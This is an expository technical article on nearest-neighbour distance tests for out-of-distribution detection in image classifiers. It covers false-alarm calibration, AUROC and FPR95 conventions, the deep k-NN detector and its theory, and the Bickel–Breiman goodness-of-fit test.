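# Nearest-neighbour goodness-of-fit tests as calibrated out-of-distribution detectors

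## What a calibrated alarm promises and what nearest-neighbour distances measure

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from a distribution other than the one a model was trained for. All other inputs are in-distribution. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) introduces the problem with an image classifier that recognises certain types of skin lesion but receives a picture of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion at all. The classifier has no category for such a picture and puts it in one of the lesion categories anyway. Its confidence is not a reliable warning. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) points out that models can attach misleading confidence values to inputs of kinds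 absent from their training. A clinic using this classifier therefore also needs a detector, a second piece of software that separates the pictures the classifier should handle from those that should go to a dermatologist.

Many detectors measure distances. A trained network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, before it outputs class scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) store the embeddings of the training images as a reference sample. They flag a new image if the distance from its embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in that sample, the k-NN distance, exceeds a threshold. The threshold is typically set so that about 95% of in-distribution images pass.

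An alarm calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate is meant to flag 5% of ordinary images, but whether it does depends on which images were used to set the threshold. Since 1983, statisticians have had nearest-neighbour tests whose behaviour on unshifted data follows from theory, so a user can set the false-alarm rate in advance. These tests are hard to apply to a trained network because the density of its embeddings is unknown and successive inputs, such as video frames, often depend on one another.

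### The terms of the promise

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the default assumption that nothing unusual is going on. For the clinic's detector, the null hypothesis is that the new picture comes from the in-distribution. The test computes one number from the data, called the test statistic. The null distribution is the distribution of that statistic when the null hypothesis is true.

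Orloff and Bloom (2022), in the MIT course notes *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing I*, illustrate a significance test with ten tosses of a coin. For a fair coin, the number of heads has a known binomial distribution. Someone who calls the coin unfair on seeing 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 heads will wrongly reject a fair coin with probability 0.11. Statisticians call this mistake a type I error. For a detector, its frequency is the false-alarm rate, which is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags. To bring the rate under 5%, the tosser has to call the coin unfair only on 0, 1, 9 or 10 heads, which a fair coin produces with probability 0.022. A test is calibrated if its actual false-alarm rate is no higher than the stated one, so a test with a stated rate of 5% and an actual rate of 2.2% is calibrated, though somewhat conservative.

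The p-value is the probability, when nothing has shifted, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. In ten tosses of a fair coin, nine heads have a two-sided p-value of 0.022 and eight heads have one of 0.11. For a k-NN distance, the p-value is the probability that an ordinary new input would lie at least as far from the reference sample. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) note in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* that p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis if the statistic varies continuously. The rule "flag when the p-value is at most α" then has a false-alarm rate of exactly α for any α the user picks. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues also criticize most detectors that monitor a trained network for having no meaningful error guarantee, and their designers for not stating which hypothesis they test.

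Power is the probability that a test flags a given real shift. With the wider set of outcomes, Orloff and Bloom's test has power 0.18 against a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and 0.38 against one that lands heads 70% of the time. Calibration does not guarantee power. A device that ignores its input and sounds at random 5% of the time is perfectly calibrated. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that its calibration of a robot monitor bounds only false alarms, because bounding misses would require assumptions about the OOD cases or examples of failure. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) observe in *The Signal in the Noise* that in-distribution data are enough to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, but weighing false alarms against misses also requires OOD data. No single test has the most power against every shift. As theory would suggest, Haroush and colleagues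 found that none of the detectors they compared performed best on every pair of datasets.

### Three questions that sound alike

A user may first want to know whether a single input is out of distribution. Haroush and colleagues state the null hypothesis for an image as "it comes from the distribution of one of the training classes". Rejecting it affects only the prediction for that image.

A goodness-of-fit test checks a batch of new inputs, tested together, against one fully specified distribution. *Multivariate Goodness of Fit Procedures for Unbinned Data* (Palombo, 2011) reviews such tests for particle physicists, who have a fitted formula for the density and want to know how well it describes their measurements. The owner of an image classifier has no such formula for its embeddings.

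The owner does have a reference sample. A two-sample test checks whether the batch and the reference sample came from the same distribution, without specifying that distribution. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on pretrained networks for tabular data, poses the problem this way and counts a batch as in-distribution if it comes from the same input distribution as the calibration batches. The false-alarm guarantee requires only that the batches be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It needs no density and does not depend on the number of dimensions.

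The answers can disagree. A clinic that normally sends a mixture of ten lesion types might send a thousand pictures of one common, harmless type of mole. Each picture is ordinary, so a single-input detector should not raise an alarm, but the batch clearly does not match the reference sample. Conversely, a single-input detector should flag one photograph of a shoe among a thousand lesions, but that photograph barely changes a batch statistic. Haroush and colleagues criticize earlier batch tests for neural networks for being unable to flag a single observation.

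The unit of a false alarm also changes. At a million images a day, a 5% rate per image means 50,000 wrongly flagged images, while a 5% rate per batch of a thousand means 50 wrongly flagged batches. Some methods apply a batch test to a single input. Bomatter and colleagues, for example, transform one image into a vector whose many coordinates should look like independent draws from a normal distribution, then run a goodness-of-fit test on the coordinates as if they were a batch.

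### What the distance estimates

It is not obvious that the distance to a few stored points should say anything about a distribution. The link is a short calculation. Let $f$ be the density of the in-distribution data in $m$ dimensions, take $n$ reference points, and let $r$ be the distance from a point $x$ to its k-th nearest neighbour among them. The ball of radius $r$ around $x$ holds $k$ of the $n$ points, so it should hold about $k/n$ of the probability. If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, that probability is also $f(x)$ times the ball's volume. Setting the two equal gives

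$$\hat f(x) = \frac{k}{n\,v_m\,r^m}, \qquad v_m = \frac{\pi^{m/2}}{\Gamma(m/2+1)},$$

where $v_m$ is the volume of the ball of radius 1 (π in the plane, 4π/3 in space) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. *Model selection of stochastic simulation algorithm based on generalized divergence measures* (2014) credits the estimate to Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry. A simple kernel estimate fixes the volume and counts the points that fall inside. The k-NN estimate, as *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) explains, fixes the count and lets the volume adjust, so the ball grows where data are sparse.

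For example, with 1,000 reference points in the plane and k = 10, input A has its tenth neighbour at distance 0.1. The circle around A with that radius has area 0.0314 and holds 1% of the points, so the estimated density is 0.01/0.0314, or about 0.32. Input B has its tenth neighbour at distance 0.4, four times as far away. Its circle has area 0.503, so its estimated density is about 0.02, a sixteenth of A's. Flagging every input with a k-NN distance above 0.3 is therefore the same as flagging every input with an estimated density below about 0.035.

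In an embedding the exponent is much larger. Sun and colleagues scale their embeddings to length 1, which places them on the surface of a sphere and lowers the exponent from $m$ to $m-1$. The embedding for their CIFAR-10 classifier (CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes) has 512 coordinates, so the exponent is 511. If that exponent is right, a k-NN distance 10% longer means a density lower by a factor of $1.1^{511}$, about $10^{21}$. The true exponent may be far smaller, because the data may lie near a surface of much lower dimension, called the intrinsic dimension of the data. The choice of exponent doesn't affect ranking, since a longer distance means a lower estimate under any exponent, but it does affect a test that needs the value of the density.

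The estimate is also noisy. As $n$ grows with $k$ fixed, $n$ times the volume of the ball tends to a Gamma distribution with shape $k$ and rate $f(x)$, a known result that *Nearest neighbor density functional estimation from inverse Laplace transform* (2018) restates. The standard deviation of that distribution is $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its mean, which is 100% for the single nearest neighbour, 32% for the tenth and 14% for the fiftieth. Input A's 0.32 is therefore uncertain by about a third in either direction. A larger $k$ reduces this noise but widens the ball, which makes the assumption of constant density inside it less accurate. Sun and colleagues quote a convergence rate in which this second error enters as $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$, which is 0.987 for their 50,000 training images, $k = 50$ and $m = 512$. The theory would support the estimated values only if this term were near zero, so any success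 the distance has as a detector must come from how it ranks the inputs.

By the Gamma law, multiplying the scaled volume by $f(x)$ gives a product whose limit is a Gamma distribution with shape $k$ and rate 1. In large samples, the product's null distribution therefore does not depend on the unknown density, unlike that of the raw distance. Bickel and Breiman based their 1983 goodness-of-fit test on this cancellation, which requires knowing $f$.

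### Good ranking, unknown false-alarm rate

Machine-learning papers mostly judge detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) explains that AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. A useless detector has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every k-NN distance would not change it. Since it involves no particular threshold, it cannot provide a false-alarm rate.

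Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how poorly AUROC can reflect a detector's error rates at a fixed threshold. They tested ODIN, a detector based on a classifier's output confidence, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Its AUROC was 99% against Tiny ImageNet, 98% against LSUN and 90% against SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They then tuned a single threshold on a fourth foreign dataset and used it for all three. At that threshold, ODIN flagged 19.56% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images and missed 17% of the SVHN images. Setting the threshold from the in-distribution scores instead reduced false alarms to 5% but increased the share of SVHN images missed to 51%. The AUROC figures are the same for both thresholds, so an operator who had read only those could not know which error rates to expect.

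FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, does refer to a threshold, but its name is easy to misread. In medicine and statistics, a "positive" is an alarm. Many papers on OOD detection instead call in-distribution inputs positive, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, and the paper by Sun and colleagues. In these papers, FPR95 is a miss rate, the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted. ODIN's 51% on house numbers is an FPR95 in this sense, while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who count OOD inputs as positive, list the same figure as a false-negative rate.

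Hendrycks and colleagues also count OOD inputs as positive, and their FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalies. For their baseline detector on CIFAR-10, it was 34.9%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions with no mention of the change. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples mistaken for in-distribution and, in the same passage, describes it as a sign of "false alarms". Both conventions were still in use in 2026, with in-distribution inputs as positive in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and OOD inputs as positive in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026). From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs missed, and "false alarm"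 refers only to the type I error.

Even the 5% built into that FPR95 describes only the data used to set the threshold. If the rate is higher on new data, the number of extra false alarms grows with traffic. At a million inputs a day, nearly all of them ordinary, a stated rate of 5% means about 50,000 false alarms. If the true rate is 8%, there are about 80,000, and somebody has to deal with 30,000 more than planned. If 1,000 of the million inputs are OOD and the detector catches every one, about one alarm in 51 is genuine at a 5% rate, compared with one in 81 at 8%.

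Setting the threshold at the plain quantile of a small calibration set can produce a gap of that size. Suppose there are 24 in-distribution scores and the threshold is their 95% quantile, the 23rd smallest. A new in-distribution score is equally likely to take any of the 25 places in the combined order, and two of those places lie above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate averages exactly 2/25, or 8%, over calibration sets. Using the largest of the 24 scores instead gives 4%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots calibrated on a few tens of demonstrations, uses the plain quantile and accordingly calls its nominal level "indicative".

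More data solves that problem but leaves two others. Haroush and colleagues warn that because a network's weights depend on its training images, those images are not exchangeable with new ones, and null distributions estimated from them can make ordinary new images look unusual. The second problem is that ordinary data drift over time. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines the goal as a threshold $\hat\tau$ with $P_{\mathrm{ID}}(s>\hat\tau)\le\alpha$, where $s$ is the OOD score and $P_{\mathrm{ID}}$ refers to current in-distribution inputs. A threshold set from scores stored at training time may not meet this goal once the inputs have drifted.

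## The deep nearest-neighbour score and its threshold

Sun and colleagues designed the k-NN score to replace the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the centre of a training class in units of that class's spread. The Mahalanobis distance suits embeddings that follow a multivariate normal distribution within each class. If they did, with known centre and spread, the squared distance would have a chi-squared null distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate, and an operator could look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate. Sun and colleagues applied the Henze–Zirkler test of multivariate normality to their embeddings and rejected normality for every class at the 5% level. With thousands of images, such a test can reject because of departures too small to matter to a detector, so the result doesn't show how much the assumption hurts in practice,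 but it does remove the justification for a chi-squared threshold. The k-NN distance requires no assumption about the shape of the classes, but it has no known null distribution.

### From image to alarm

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Run every training image $x$ through the trained network and store the output $\phi(x)$ of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.
2. Divide each stored vector by its length, so that $z=\phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$ has length 1.
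3. Compute $z$ for the new image in the same way, sort the stored vectors by their Euclidean distance from it, and take the k-th smallest distance, $r_k$.
4. Flag the image if $r_k$ exceeds the 95% threshold, which is set without any OOD images.

The method fails without step 2, which scales each vector to length 1. In-distribution vectors tend to be longer than OOD vectors, and long vectors lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two in-distribution vectors of length 20 at an angle of 20° are 6.9 apart, while an OOD vector of length 4 and a training vector of length 6 at an angle of 60° are only 5.3 apart. The raw distance therefore makes the in-distribution image look more unusual than the OOD image. After scaling, the distances are 0.35 and 1. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the detector missed nearly every OOD image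 without normalisation, which lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points.

Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure to choose $k$ from ten values between 1 and 5,000. They chose 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, so $k$ was roughly 0.1% of the reference sample in both cases. When they kept only a random 1% of the ImageNet embeddings and cut $k$ to 10, average FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%. Replacing the k-th distance with the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours also made little difference.

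### The 2022 results

The fairest way to compare the k-NN and Mahalanobis distances is on the same network, as Sun and colleagues did for two kinds of training. Cross-entropy training, the ordinary kind, only rewards correct class scores. Supervised contrastive training also pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. They used a ResNet-18 with 512-dimensional embeddings for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 with 2,048-dimensional embeddings for ImageNet. The figures are FPR95, averaged over five OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

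| In-distribution data | Training | k-NN distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy | 29.15% | 37.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive | 11.07% | 16.52% |
| ImageNet | cross-entropy | 54.68% | 87.43% |
| ImageNet | contrastive | 38.47% | 63.24% |

The contrastive Mahalanobis detector is called SSD+. The k-NN distance did better on average in all four comparisons, though SSD+ missed slightly fewer house numbers (1.51% against 2.42%). On CIFAR-10, switching from cross-entropy to contrastive training lowered the k-NN miss rate by 18 points, while switching from Mahalanobis to k-NN distance on the contrastive network lowered it by about 5. Most of the gain therefore came from the embedding. Distances between raw measurements can do far worse. In *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019), the k-th neighbour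 distance had an AUROC of only 54% on a dataset with 4,970 raw features.

The averages also combine miss rates that vary widely between datasets. The contrastive ImageNet detector missed 15.55% of texture photographs but 59.15% of the scenes in Places365. On CIFAR-10, the hardest case was CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in other classes. The k-NN detector missed 38.83% of them and SSD+ missed 45.50%.

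### Shifts close to the training data

CIFAR-100 images are an example of near-OOD data, meaning classes that resemble those in training. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes this as the hardest and most safety-relevant setting. It also warns against the common mistake of relabelling a training class as "OOD", which leaves its images in the data used to fit the detector. For a k-NN score, the reference sample would then contain neighbours of the images it is supposed to flag, and the measured performance would partly reflect this contamination.

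The k-NN distance has performed reasonably well on clean near-OOD data with small images. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that the k-NN distance ranked first on both near and far shifts among the detectors requiring no retraining in OpenOOD, a public suite of standardised tests. COMBOOD's own method beat it on most datasets. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) lists AUROCs for the k-NN distance of 90.6% on near shifts and 93.0% on far shifts from CIFAR-10, and of 80.2% and 82.4% from CIFAR-100. One of the two detectors proposed in that paper did better on far shifts, but neither did better on near shifts.

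The k-NN distance does worse on ImageNet. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, with the transformer Swin-T, it had an AUROC of 61.06% on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD dataset. The highest class probability, about the simplest score a classifier can supply, reached 71.78%. The k-NN distance did better on textures (88.51% against 83.27%). Averaged over five datasets, it had a lower AUROC than the class probability (79.57% against 82.48%) but also a lower false-positive rate (51.57% against 57.92%). The paper's new score had a false-positive rate of 39.16%. By 2026 the k-NN distance was a solid baseline, but there were better alternatives on some networks.

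How much the distance can detect depends on which differences between images the network's embeddings preserve. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applied it to embeddings from DINOv2, a large vision network trained without labels. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, its AUROC was 93.0%, while that of the Mahalanobis distance was 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing. The same embeddings were unreliable for detecting corrupted images, because DINOv2 gives a corrupted image almost the same embedding as the clean one. That similarity is useful for classification, but it leaves little difference for the distance to measure.

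A short inequality explains why no choice of threshold can repair this. For a fixed reference sample, the triangle inequality gives

$$|r_k(z)-r_k(z')|\le\lVert z-z'\rVert$$

for any two embeddings $z$ and $z'$. If the network moves an image by 0.05 when the image becomes abnormal, its k-NN distance changes by at most 0.05. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) builds a theorem on this inequality for networks trained on a single domain. Such a network may keep little besides the directions that separate its classes. If OOD images match ordinary ones in those directions, and the embeddings vary little in any others, the two groups have nearly equal k-NN distances on average.

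In driving scenes, the choice of network even determines whether the distance is worth using. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) looks for objects absent from training by comparing an image's local embeddings with a library of 100,000 reference embeddings. Its measure is average precision, which is high when the flagged pixels belong to such objects. On the StreetHazards benchmark, neighbour distances in a vision transformer scored 45.69, against 18.16 for a score computed from the model's own outputs. With a ResNet-50, neighbour distances did worse than the output-based score, at 15.30 against 23.87.

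### The Bayes theorem and its missing null distribution

Sun and colleagues support the method with a theorem, their Theorem 6.1, which relates the k-NN rule to the best possible classifier. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of incoming images is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image with embedding $z$ is in-distribution is

$$P(\mathrm{ID}\mid z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(z)+\varepsilon\,p_{\mathrm{out}}(z)},$$

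where $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the densities of in-distribution and OOD embeddings. An optimal classifier accepts the image if this probability is at least some level $\beta$. Nobody knows $p_{\mathrm{out}}$, so Sun and colleagues assume that OOD embeddings spread evenly, with constant density $c_0$, over the region where in-distribution data are sparse, and never fall in the dense region. The probability then depends on $z$ only through $p_{\mathrm{in}}(z)$, and a little algebra turns the rule into "accept if $p_{\mathrm{in}}(z)\ge t$", with

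$$t=\frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The last step replaces the unknown density with its k-NN estimate on the sphere, $k/(c\,n\,r_k^{m-1})$, where $c$ is a geometric constant. The condition becomes

$$r_k(z)\le\left(\frac{k}{c\,n\,t}\right)^{1/(m-1)},$$

which is the k-NN detector. Since Sun and colleagues also use $t$ to mark where the dense region begins, the two rules agree exactly, for any sample and any $k$. The agreement is with a Bayes rule that takes the estimated density at face value. Agreement with the true optimum would also require an accurate estimate, which their convergence rate does not promise in 512 dimensions.

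The theorem justifies ranking images by distance, but it does not give the false-alarm rate, which depends on how much of the in-distribution data lies in sparse regions. Suppose two clinics both set $\beta=1/2$, and a fifth of the incoming pictures at each are OOD, so $t=0.25\,c_0$. At the first clinic, all ordinary pictures fall in the dense region. At the second, 80% do, and the other 20% are spread evenly over the sparse region, where their density is $0.2\,c_0$, just below $t$. The sparse region is the same at both clinics, so $c_0$, $t$ and the distance threshold are also the same. Given exact densities, the first clinic has no false alarms and the second flags 20% of its ordinary pictures.

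The even-spread assumption bounds the false-alarm rate. The sparse region has volume $1/c_0$ and the in-distribution density there is below $t$, so at most $t/c_0$ of the ordinary pictures can lie in it (25% in the example). But this bound increases with $\varepsilon$, the share of OOD inputs, which an operator does not know, and a calibrated test has to keep its false-alarm rate whatever that share is. In practice, operators set the threshold at a percentile of observed distances instead of using the formula.

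The assumption that OOD data are spread evenly also fits near-OOD data poorly, because they cluster next to the training classes or overlap them. This means $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ can be high where $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ is high, so the optimal rule has to compare the two densities. *OODD* (2025) moves towards such a comparison by adjusting both density estimates according to how close an input is to a stored dictionary of likely OOD examples. It calls the adjusted estimates "calibrated", but the adjustment changes how inputs are ranked and provides no bound on false alarms.

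### Guarantees for separating anomalies

Gu and colleagues proved stronger results about nearest-neighbour distances, in a setting where the reference sample itself contains a share $\varepsilon$ of unlabelled anomalies. They study the distance to a measure, which combines the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from a point $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d(x)=\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k r_i(x)^q\right)^{1/q}.$$

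With $q=1$ this is the average neighbour distance, and as $q$ grows without limit it becomes the k-th neighbour distance.

Their argument is easiest to follow for the k-th neighbour distance. Let $p=k/n$ be the share of the sample that the ball around a point must hold, and let every anomaly lie at least $\eta$ away from the region of normal data. A ball around an anomaly with radius below $\eta$ contains nothing but anomalies, so it holds at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability. If $p>\varepsilon$, the ball has to grow to radius $\eta$ or more. (If $p\le\varepsilon$, a tight clump of anomalies can supply all of its own neighbours and escape notice.) Around a normal point, Gu and colleagues assume that a ball of radius $r$ holds at least $a\,r^b$ of the normal data, where $b$ is the intrinsic dimension and $a$ is larger deep inside the normal region than near its edge. That ball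 reaches the required share at a radius of at most

$$\left(\frac{p}{a(1-\varepsilon)}\right)^{1/b}.$$

If this radius is below $\eta$, the normal point ranks below every anomaly. With $b=2$, $\varepsilon=1\%$, $p=2\%$ and $\eta=0.2$, an interior point with $a=3$ has a radius of at most 0.08, so it ranks below every anomaly. For a point near the edge with $a=0.3$, the bound is 0.26, so an anomaly may or may not outrank it.

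Those radii refer to the true distribution, and a finite sample adds error. Gu and colleagues bound the error in the k-th neighbour distance by a constant $C$ times a computable quantity. For a sample the size of CIFAR-10's training set, with $k=50$, 512 dimensions and 95% confidence, the bound is about $0.49\,C$ for arbitrary new points and $0.0037\,C$ for the sample's own points. Distances between unit vectors never exceed 2, so the $0.49\,C$ bound is useful only if $C$ is small, and $C$ depends on the unknown distribution.

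The result covers nearly any distribution of anomalies that is separated from the normal data, and it shows that mistakes can occur only at the edge of the normal region. Deriving a false-alarm rate from it would require knowing how much of the normal data lies near that edge, as well as the values of $\eta$, $a$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$ needed to place a threshold in the gap. None of these is available for a learned embedding, and near-OOD data may leave no gap.

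### What the threshold guarantees

Neither theorem yields a false-alarm rate, so the rate has to come from the data used to set the threshold. Benchmark tables don't provide it, because FPR95 sets the threshold so that 5% of the in-distribution evaluation images are flagged, however good the detector is. Sun and colleagues do at least use the same FPR95 threshold for every OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to evaluations that let the threshold vary between OOD datasets, since a deployed model needs one threshold before anyone knows what will arrive.

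The same circularity can occur outside benchmarks. *DANTE* (2026), a search for unusual signals in data from the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, set its first threshold at the 99th percentile of 150,000 anomaly-free segments. *DANTE* notes that this fixes the false-positive rate at 1% on those segments but does not by itself establish the rate on new ones, even with a sample that large.

It is safer to take the percentile from in-distribution images not used in training, as *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) does. If those images and future ones are exchangeable, a rank argument shows that the false-alarm rate is controlled on average over calibration sets. Conformal p-values rely on the same argument. An operator with only one calibration set may want a guarantee for that set. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration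 and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) considers thresholds that keep the true rate below a target with 95% confidence, and warns that 150 normal images are too few for a 1% target.

The most cautious threshold the data can provide is the largest of the $n$ calibration scores. For independent scores with a continuous distribution, the true false-alarm rate at that threshold exceeds $\alpha$ with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, the chance that all $n$ scores fall below the top $\alpha$ of the distribution. For $\alpha=1\%$ and $n=150$, this probability is 22%. Reducing it below 5% requires 299 images for $\alpha=1\%$, or 59 for $\alpha=5\%$. The images must be effectively independent, so 299 photographs of the same few objects would not be enough.

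Even a well-set threshold controls only the overall false-alarm rate for a particular mix of inputs. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that a single threshold produces very different false-alarm rates from class to class. Suppose one of ten equally common classes has a rate of 14% and the others 4%, for an overall rate of 5%. If that class grows to half of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 9%, even though every input still belongs to a class the model was trained on. In simulations with a CIFAR-10 network, the rate deviated further from a 5% target as the class mix moved further from the original, by about one percentage point in one example.

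### Training embeddings and fresh embeddings

Many operators have no images to spare, so they set the threshold from the reference sample itself. *DSDE* (2024) defines both its threshold and its p-values from the scores of the training inputs. The software library DataEval includes a k-NN detector that scores its reference data when fitted and, by default, treats 95% of those data as normal. The accuracy of the false-alarm rate then depends on whether the network was trained on the reference images.

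The shortcut is nearly harmless for a network trained on other data. The code has to exclude each reference point from its own list of neighbours, or the nearest distance would always be zero. A reference point then has $n-1$ possible neighbours and a new point has $n$, so reference distances tend to be very slightly larger, which raises the threshold and produces slightly fewer alarms.

Training on the reference images pushes the error the other way, because the network adjusts its weights to bring the training images of each class together but does not do this for new images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained three kinds of network on five image datasets, well past the point of zero training errors. They then divided the variance of the embeddings within classes by the variance between class centres.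 In many settings this ratio fell towards zero on training images, but it never became negligible on test images for any dataset. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, even the training images kept some variance, but the test images still varied far more.

If the training embeddings of each class collapsed to a single point, the distances within each class and the k-NN threshold would all be zero, and the detector would flag any fresh image whose embedding did not land exactly on one of those points. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 would not help. Partial collapse has a milder effect. Suppose that fresh embeddings scatter around their class centre 20% more widely than training embeddings do. The typical distance between two training embeddings is proportional to $\sqrt{1+1}$, and the typical distance between a fresh and a training embedding to $\sqrt{1+1.2^2}$, which is about 10% more. The number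 of extra false alarms depends on how tightly the distances cluster below the threshold.

Hui and colleagues used no data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and trained for unusually long, both of which favour collapse. They did not measure k-NN distances or false alarms. Galesso and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from ordinary training runs, in which detection performance tended to peak before the network had fully converged and then decline. They attribute the decline to overconfidence, so it is at most consistent with the geometric explanation.

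Direct measurements of the false-alarm rate are scarce. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) report one for radar-image classifiers in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained a ResNet-20 on simulated images with heavy random noise added, computed the k-NN distances within a reference set of such images, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. A calibrated detector should flag about 100 of 10,000 fresh in-distribution images. For $k=1$, four separately trained networks flagged 162, 130, 155 and 164. Across all four networks and $k=1$, 10 and 100, the false-alarm rate ranged from 1.0% to 1.7%.

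Rainey and colleagues regard these rates as close to the nominal 1%. The absolute differences are small, but most of the twelve rates are at least 30% too high. If the images were independent, an expected count of 100 would vary by about 10, so a count of 160 would be hard to explain by chance. But the 10,000 images are noisy versions of only 539 simulated ones, which makes chance variation larger. They also show the vehicles from a slightly higher radar elevation than the training images do, so a small genuine shift may account for part of the excess. The noise changed throughout training, which gave the network little opportunity to memorise particular images. The experiment is compatible with a modest training effect but cannot isolate one.

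Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, found an even smaller gap between training and test images. They converted the k-NN distance of an image into the share of training images with a larger distance, and combined it with two similar measures, one for how well a network reconstructs the image and one for classification confidence. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the combined score averaged 0.444 for training images and 0.441 for test images, against 0.075 for deliberately distorted ones. Their embedding had only two dimensions and they stopped training early, so there was less scope for collapse. An average can also hide a difference in the tail, where the threshold lies.

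*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) describes a detector called SPARKER, whose threshold would be biased if it were set on the data used in the fit. The paper sets it on held-out data without anomalies instead, which avoids having to guess the size of the bias. The measured false-alarm rate per point matched the nominal 5% for SPARKER and every other method in the comparison.

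A detector with a correct false-alarm rate can still flag many images that the classifier gets right. Rainey and colleagues also ran their detectors on the original simulated images, without the added noise. With $k=1$, the four detectors flagged between 48% and 92% of these images, and the four networks classified between 91% and 99% of them correctly. The images had shifted away from the noisy training data, so these were not false alarms in the statistical sense, but an operator who rejected every flagged image would have discarded mostly correct classifications.

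## The Bickel–Breiman test against a known density

A raw k-NN distance has no known null distribution. Bickel and Breiman (1983), in *Sums of Functions of Nearest Neighbor Distances, Moment Bounds, Limit Theorems*, obtained one by converting each distance into a probability. Their goodness-of-fit test compares a batch of $n$ inputs with a known density $g$. Because $g$ must be known, the test cannot be used directly on a learned embedding. However, it is the simplest nearest-neighbour test whose false-alarm rate follows from theory, and its limits are easiest to see when the density is known.

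### From an empty ball to a uniform value

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the batch, and let $R_i$ be the distance from $X_i$ to its nearest neighbour among the other $n-1$ inputs. The coverage $C_i$ is the probability that $g$ assigns to the ball of radius $R_i$ around $X_i$. The balls are smaller in denser regions, but under the null hypothesis all the coverages have the same distribution.

To see why, hold $X_i$ fixed and let a ball around it grow. Its coverage rises continuously from 0 towards 1, so at some radius it equals any chosen probability $p$. The coverage $C_i$ exceeds $p$ exactly when the ball of that radius contains none of the other inputs. Each of them misses the ball with probability $1-p$, and they are independent, so

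$$P(C_i>p)=(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

Neither the position of $X_i$ nor the shape of $g$ appears on the right. Setting $p=t/n$ gives

$$P(nC_i>t)=\left(1-\frac tn\right)^{n-1}\longrightarrow e^{-t}.$$

In large batches, $nC_i$ therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the density and the number of dimensions, so $e^{-nC_i}$ is nearly uniform between 0 and 1.

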